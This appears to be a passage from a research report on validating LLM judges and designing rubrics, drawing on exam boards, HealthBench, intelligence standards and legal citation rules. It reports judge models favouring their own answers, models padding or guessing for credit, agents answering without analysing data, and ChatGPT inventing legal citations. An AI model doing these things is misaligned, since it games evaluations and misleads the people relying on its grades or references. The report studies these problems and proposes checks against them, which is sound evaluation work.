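Two older problems with automated judges are that they tend to rate longer answers higher and that the order of two answers can affect which one they rate higher. Grading each pair in both orders exposes the order effect. A checklist should reduce the length bias, because an extra sentence adds no points unless it meets a criterion. But a longer answer still has more chances to include a required fact, so a benchmark should check whether padding raises scores.

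### Judges that favor their own answers

Judges often grade their own answers too leniently, even when the criteria leave no room for opinion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. For answers that failed a criterion, they computed

$$\frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

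One measure of a judge's bias toward its own answers is the rate at which it passes its own failures divided by the rate at which it passes other models' failures. Rates of 6% and 4%, for example, give a ratio of 1.5. On coding problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of twelve judges. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so the ratio probably compares two small error rates. On tests of simple writing instructions, only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

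On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, judges' bias toward their own answers changed models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than those about accuracy. Not all judges showed it, and two Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the bias on the writing instructions but did not remove it.

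Judges can favor their own answers even when the author's name is hidden. In another medical test, described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer made the bias slightly smaller. More capable judges were no less biased in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

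How much judges favor their own model family varies with the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges favored stories from their own family only slightly.

Regrading answers with a judge from another company can show whether a judge's bias toward its own or related models affects a result. Jeong had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade answers that GLM-5.1 had judged. Opus's own pass rate rose from 37.8% to 40.5%, but the rate for GLM-5, a relative of the first judge, rose by more. No model's rate changed by more than 4.1 points, and the top three models stayed in the same order.

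### How to validate a judge

**Planted errors.** A tester can take an answer known to be right and make copies with one error each. A copy of answer E in the lung example could name smooth muscle cells, give a mean of 2.87, or cite the PubMed number of the paper about night-shift nurses. The share of copies the judge accepts for each kind of error shows how often it misses that kind. The tester should also make copies that stay correct but are reworded or include true background facts. If the judge rejects the reworded copies or prefers the ones with added background, it is responding to style.

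Jeong used planted errors to test a different automatic check, which flags questions that aren't really open, such as those about trials that have already reported results. It caught all 34 planted cases and flagged none of 12 genuine ones. Because the samples are small, the check could still miss about 8% of such cases and flag about 22% of genuine questions, based on 95% confidence limits. The test also covers only the kinds of error that the tester thought to plant. Jeong does not claim similar accuracy for questions that an ordinary paper or guideline has since settled.

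**Computed keys.** If a program can calculate the answers to some questions, a tester can hide those answers from the judge and measure $r$ and $f$ directly. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives an estimate of true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{\text{reported accuracy} - f}{1 - r - f}$$

For Opus without the key, this is (0.230 − 0.111) / (1 − 0.307 − 0.111), or 0.204, which is correct because the error rates come from the same answers. Applying those average rates to the database set-up alone would give a badly wrong result. Opus's figure for that set-up was 66.4%, which the formula would raise to 95%, although the true figure was 52.6%. The average rates don't fit because Opus accepted far more wrong answers from the database set-up than from the others. Testers therefore need separate error rates for each system they compare. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes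 a statistical model for estimating such biases.

Open questions have no answer key that can be computed, so experts have to grade a sample of the answers. This matters most in specialised science, where RAND found that existing automated judges match experts poorly. The sample should include answers from every system, and at least two experts should grade each answer before seeing the judge's verdict. The judge's agreement with the experts can then be compared with the experts' agreement with each other.

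A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 10 of 100 answers that experts marked wrong, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. When only a fifth of answers are wrong, experts have to read about 500 to find 100 wrong ones. They can concentrate on answers where two judges disagree, as long as they also sample answers where the judges agree and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If a question asks for a median over hundreds of papers, even experts can't check the answer by reading, so the tester has to compute the correct answer.

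## How open-ended answers are graded in examinations and professions

Examination boards and professional bodies have long graded free-text answers, and several give separate credit for evidence and for general knowledge. Their rules depend on conditions that don't hold for a language model. A school examiner sets questions on a known syllabus and students answer in a closed room, so a right answer usually shows that the student learned the material or worked it out. A model has been trained on much of the literature behind a question, and possibly on the question itself.

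### Point-based marking

In a point-based scheme, examiners have a list of acceptable statements and give a mark for each one they find. Notes beside the list cover answers that don't match it. AQA, the exam board with the "right + wrong = wrong" rule for lists, uses three instructions in its science exams:

- "Allow" introduces an alternative answer that earns the mark.
- "Ignore" covers a statement that is irrelevant or insufficient. It earns nothing, but the student can still get the mark by adding something correct.
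- "Do not accept" covers a wrong answer that costs the mark even if the student also gives the right one.

Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers* has the same distinction but writes "NOT" for the last instruction.

Suppose the mark for the VELN2 question goes to "pericytes", and graders have notes to allow "the pericyte cluster", ignore facts about the gene's function, and reject smooth muscle cells as the highest. Answer A then scores nothing, answer B loses the mark, and answer E keeps it because it puts smooth muscle cells second. Such notes suit a judge model because it only has to assess particular statements, but whoever writes the notes has to anticipate those statements. An exam board can learn the common mistakes from thousands of scripts, while a benchmark writer first has to collect answers from many models.

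In England's national science tests for primary schools, pupils get no credit for merely repeating information from the question. One question in the Standards and Testing Agency's *2016 science sampling tests Mark schemes* (2016) gives smallpox deaths by age and asks about the pattern that younger people were more likely to die. A pupil gets the mark for pointing out that more people died at 20 than at 10, which doesn't fit the pattern. "240 people died at 20 years" gets no mark because it copies a figure from the table without interpreting it. The scheme calls this answer insufficient rather than incorrect, so a pupil who also wrote a correct statement would still get the mark. Under the same rule, a model would get no credit for restating the background in a question.

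The usual rule for calculations, which AQA and Cambridge both follow, is to give full marks for a correct number with no working. This is reasonable in an exam, because a student is unlikely to have memorised the result of a calculation written for that exam. The rule works badly for language models, because a model may have memorised the result of a published analysis and would get full marks for recalling it.

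Cambridge's physics mark scheme includes method marks, and a student who doesn't show the method can't earn the later marks that depend on it. A benchmark could adopt a similar rule, giving the mark for "pericytes" only if the agent's record of its run includes a calculation of mean expression. An agent that never opened the file would then get no mark. Graders would still need an edited file to catch an agent that ran the calculation but ignored the result.

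Examiners also avoid penalising one slip twice. In an example from AQA's *Supporting ITT* (2024), a guide for trainee teachers, a student forgets to convert a volume before calculating an amount of a chemical. The student loses one mark but keeps the other three for using the wrong number correctly in the later steps. An agent that reads the right column and then makes an arithmetic error deserves similar treatment.

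### Marking by level

AQA grades longer answers by level instead. The examiner starts at the lowest level and moves up until the description of a level fits the answer as a whole. For a four-mark question that asks students to explain something, the levels are:

| Level | Marks | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3–4 | Relevant reasons or causes, given in detail and logically linked |
| 1 | 1–2 | Points stated simply, with no attempt to link them |
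| None | 0 | No relevant content |

The examiner then picks a mark within the level by comparing the answer with examples the lead examiner has marked. The scheme lists points a student might make, but examiners must credit other valid points, and a student can get full marks without covering the whole list.

In one question in the 2024 guide, students compare two types of cup. A student who explained why each feature was an advantage or a disadvantage, and gave the difference in production cost, got all four marks. Another student, who listed general advantages and disadvantages but only repeated information from the question's table, got one mark.

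When used to grade language models, level marking gives little reward for padding, because graders don't add up marks for separate points, and it lets an unexpected but sound answer reach the top level. But it relies more on the grader's overall impression, which is a risk with judge models because they tend to be too generous to long answers. The lead examiner's marked examples are the part most worth copying. A judge model could receive several marked answers at each level, including a fluent one that deserves a low mark.

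AQA advises teachers to encourage students to always attempt these questions, because any relevant information may earn a mark. This advice is sensible under AQA's rules, but in a benchmark the same incentive encourages models to guess.

### A separate score for evidence

Science teachers in the United States often ask students to divide an explanation into a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. Katherine McNeill and Joseph Krajcik developed a widely used rubric that scores each part from 0 to 2. Evidence gets 2 if it is appropriate and sufficient, 1 if it is appropriate but insufficient, and 0 if it is missing or irrelevant to the claim.

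Under these rules, answer D in the lung example gets full credit for its claim and none for its evidence. Answer E gets full credit for both but little for reasoning, because it doesn't state that the highest mean determines the answer, a step a student could add in one sentence. A single overall mark would not show which part of each answer was missing or weak.

A teacher usually knows the data because the class collected them, but a judge needs the data file or an answer key computed from it to score the evidence. Reasoning is the part a model can most easily write without analyzing the data, because it consists of general principles found in textbooks.

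### Supplied documents and outside knowledge

History examiners have gone further and given supplied evidence and outside knowledge separate points. The clearest case is the document-based question in Advanced Placement US History, a course that lets American high school students earn university credit. The question in the College Board's *AP United States History Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary Set 1* (2025) asks how far the federal government's role in the economy changed from 1932 to 1980. It comes with seven documents, and essays can earn seven points:

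| Criterion | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis | 1 | A defensible claim with a line of reasoning |
| Context | 1 | A broader development relevant to the question |
| Evidence from the documents | 2 | One point for accurately describing three documents, two for supporting an argument with four |
| Evidence beyond the documents | 1 | A specific, relevant fact that is in neither the question nor the documents |
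| Sourcing | 1 | For two documents, why the author's viewpoint, purpose, situation or audience matters to the argument |
| Complexity | 1 | A sophisticated argument or especially effective use of evidence |

Students earn no credit for quoting a document without describing it, or for misreading it. For sourcing, they have to explain how a document's context is relevant, for instance that competition with the Soviet Union influenced the decision to pay for interstate highways. Writing only that "Document 3 was photographed during the Cold War" isn't enough. The College Board's *AP History 2020 Exam Administration Rubric* (2020) shows that students normally had to give such an explanation for three documents at that time. The *AP United States History 2026 Free-Response Questions* (2026) still use this question format.

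A grader of scientific answers could use the same two columns. An answer about VELN2 would earn the points for supplied evidence by citing the means in the file, and the point for outside knowledge by noting that textbooks associate the gene with smooth muscle. That note would help a reader see that the result is unusual, but it couldn't make up for leaving out a mean.

Total scores need more careful interpretation, because an essay that ignores every document can still get three points for its thesis, context and outside evidence, and perhaps a fourth for complexity. The College Board also tolerates factual errors that don't detract from the essay, because students write under time pressure. A benchmark for data analysis should report the document score separately or set a minimum for it.

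The separation between the columns is also weaker for a model. Two of the documents are a 1962 address by President Kennedy and Barry Goldwater's 1964 speech accepting the Republican nomination. Most students see these texts for the first time in the exam, but a model has probably read them in training and could describe them from memory. A tester would have to use unpublished documents or change details in the published ones.

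New York's state history exam also requires students to combine documents with their own knowledge. Its *U.S. Hist. & Gov't. Rating Guide* (2026) bars teachers from scoring their own students' papers. Likewise, no model should grade its own answers on a benchmark. Because model judges sometimes favour related models, other models from the same developer shouldn't grade them either.

### Key features and negative points in medicine

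Key-features examinations test only the few decisions in a case on which the outcome depends. The Medical Council of Canada introduced them into its licensing exam in the 1990s. A candidate reads a short case, then writes an answer or chooses from a long menu, for example up to three tests to order immediately. Choosing more than the permitted number scores zero on that question, so candidates can't gain by ordering every test in the hope of including the right one. Examiners can also give zero for a dangerous choice.

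The limit is easy to copy, and it appears in the question, so a model is given the rule before it answers. The written version is better to copy than the menu version, because a menu lets a model eliminate options. Both versions test clinical judgment, which includes remembered knowledge.

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, penalises harmful content instead of limiting the number of choices. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians helped to build it, and that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, each criterion $j$ for a conversation has a weight $w_j$ between −10 and 10. The grader sets $z_j$ to 1 if the response has the feature described and 0 if it doesn't. A response can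 earn at most the sum of the positive weights, so its score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

A response with enough faults scores below zero. The benchmark raises a negative average to zero but leaves individual negative scores unchanged, so a harmful response still lowers the average.

OpenBioRQ's checklists treat faults differently. They give points for avoiding a fault, which is how "I don't know" got 0.28 on the question about Alzheimer's disease. The table below rescores the earlier answers with faults as penalties, and adds a version of the memory summary that invents a citation. (The careful review keeps its half credit on one criterion, which HealthBench wouldn't allow.)

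| Answer | Points for avoiding faults | Penalties for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Summary from memory | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Summary from memory with an invented citation | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| "I don't know" | 0.28 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the summary from memory passes under the first rule and fails under the second. Penalties therefore seem the better choice for this purpose, but they still let points earned elsewhere offset a fault. A response that earns all 15 available points and commits a fault worth −8 scores 7/15, or 0.47. A grader who considers a fault disqualifying needs a separate rule for it.

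HealthBench's criteria mostly describe what a good response contains, so a model can meet many of them from memory. OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional for clinical tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. If the physicians looked up every answer and the model looked up none, criteria of this kind might not show the difference.

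### Sources and uncertainty in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts often write about questions that nobody can settle at the time, so their reviewers can't rely on an answer key. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and required it to review analysts' reports. Two of its directives are especially relevant to grading models.

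One of the nine standards in ODNI's Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to separate the information they received from their own assumptions and judgments. Another rules out the fault in answer C, which is avoiding difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong.

The directive also defines probability words. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. A grader can use these ranges to turn a hedge into a number, but only if the prompt includes them. If a model's answer is "very likely pericytes" and the grader uses the midpoint of 87.5%, the Brier score is 0.02 when pericytes is right and 0.77 when it is wrong.

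Analysts may not state the likelihood of an event in the same sentence as their confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. An answer about human lungs in general might say that pericytes very likely express VELN2 most strongly, then say in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the data come from three donors. A grader could score the probability against the truth and check the remark about donors against the file.

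Analysts should also name indicators that would change their judgment. Doing so comes close to stating what evidence the judgment rests on. A tester could ask an agent which result in the file would change its answer, create a file with that result, and run the agent again. For example, if the agent said that a higher mean in fibroblasts would change its answer, the tester could edit the data so that fibroblasts had the higher mean and check whether the answer changed.

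Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to cite a source when they refer to it directly or when a specific judgment depends on it. They must cite the most original suitable source, give an identifier that leads a reader to it, and explain its relevance if that isn't apparent. Background reading goes in a separate, optional list. The agency must keep a record, normally for at least a year, of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages.

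A benchmark could adopt nearly all of this. Saved copies would solve the problem of dead links, and two lists would stop a model from presenting general background as evidence. The word "depends" is the weak point, because the directive assumes that analysts know which sources shaped their judgment, whereas a model can list a paper it attached after writing the answer. A tester can check the lists by altering the relevant fact in a source. The answer should change if that source is on the first list, but not if it is on the second.

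A December 2024 standard extends the citation rules to public and commercial data and to AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network.

ODNI grades a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard (Bishop, 2024, *Benchmarking Best Practices*). Scores have risen over time, and even many critics consider the standards an improvement on earlier practice. But a report can follow good procedure and still reach a wrong conclusion, so graders of models should use process scores alongside an answer key wherever one exists.

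### Invented authorities in court

In court, a lawyer who cites a real case that doesn't support the argument will probably lose the point, but one who cites a nonexistent case risks a penalty even if the client deserves to win. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

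Benchmarks can copy the order of checks used in examinations and professions. A grader should look up every reference before assessing the argument, and the penalty for an invented reference should stand even if the answer is correct. The grader should record citations to the wrong paper separately.

Other parts of the legal system are harder to reproduce. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check every cited case, and the lawyer who signs a filing risks money and reputation. A model's answer often has no opponent to check it and no one who signs for it. Lawyers can also search fairly complete collections of published decisions, so failing to find a cited case is stronger evidence that it was invented than failing to find a scientific reference.

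### How closely human markers agree

Human markers' consistency with one another limits how closely any automated grader can match them. For numerical marks, researchers often measure that consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the markers. The ICC is 1 when markers agree perfectly and near 0 when their marks are unrelated.

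In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities mark 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using eight of ODNI's nine standards. The markers had a two-hour training session and discussed sample reports until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. In *Enhancing learning outcomes through post-discussion homework*, two markers scored 108 university psychology assignments on criteria that included how well students justified their claims with evidence. In *A comprehensive framework for legal dispute analysis integrating prompt engineering*, ten legal experts rated the output of AI systems.

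| Material | ICC for one marker | ICC for the average of several |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | 0.37 | 0.61 for 3 markers, 0.90 for 15 |
| Psychology assignments | 0.72 | 0.83 for 2 markers |
| AI legal analysis | 0.71 | 0.96 for 10 markers |

The psychology markers had reviewed earlier assignments together, and one of them had written the marking criteria, which may partly explain their better agreement. Agreement also depends on the criterion. The legal experts' kappa was 0.81 for safety and harm but 0.58 for style of expression. In the intelligence study, dropping the standard on visual information raised the ICC for three markers from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of markers.

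The intelligence figures may not apply to ODNI's own reviewers, who have more experience but also face harder material. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* reports that training can substantially improve agreement. There is little other evidence. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, writes that nobody had published research on the scale's reliability before 2017, when van Gelder's group began studying it. The same group ran the study with 15 markers.

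Averages are more reliable because markers' individual errors partly cancel. If one marker has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ independent markers has a reliability of about

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For the intelligence reports, with $r$ = 0.366, the formula predicts 0.63 for three markers and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured values. It doesn't apply to repeated runs of one judge model, because the model tends to repeat its errors.

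Reliability also limits how well a judge can appear to perform. Suppose a judge gave every report exactly the average mark of a very large group of markers. Its expected correlation with a single marker would be only about $\sqrt{r}$, or 0.60 for the intelligence reports. The correlation would be about 0.78 with the average of three markers and about 0.95 with the average of fifteen. So a correlation of 0.60 with one expert could come from an excellent judge or a mediocre one, and distinguishing the two requires a larger panel. A judge can therefore also agree with a marker better than two markers agree with each other without having superhuman skill.

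Physicians who grade yes-or-no criteria often disagree as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. At least two physicians judged whether each response met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Assuming two physicians graded each case, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was about 0.36. The benchmark's usual judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

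Selecting physicians more strictly wouldn't reduce disagreement much. Differences in how harshly individuals graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to particular cases. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Benchmark writers might reduce disagreement a little by adding missing context and clarifying ambiguous wording. When a conversation had either problem, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain, though these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

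Physicians disagree outside benchmarks too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant 75.3% of the time overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. They also cite trials in which psychiatrists' diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

A tester can use the formula for averages to decide how many experts to hire. The intelligence reports would need six markers and the psychology assignments two to reach an ICC of 0.75, which Marcoci and colleagues treat as the threshold for excellent agreement. One careful person who checks the code may be enough for a question like the one about VELN2, where a program can compute the answer.
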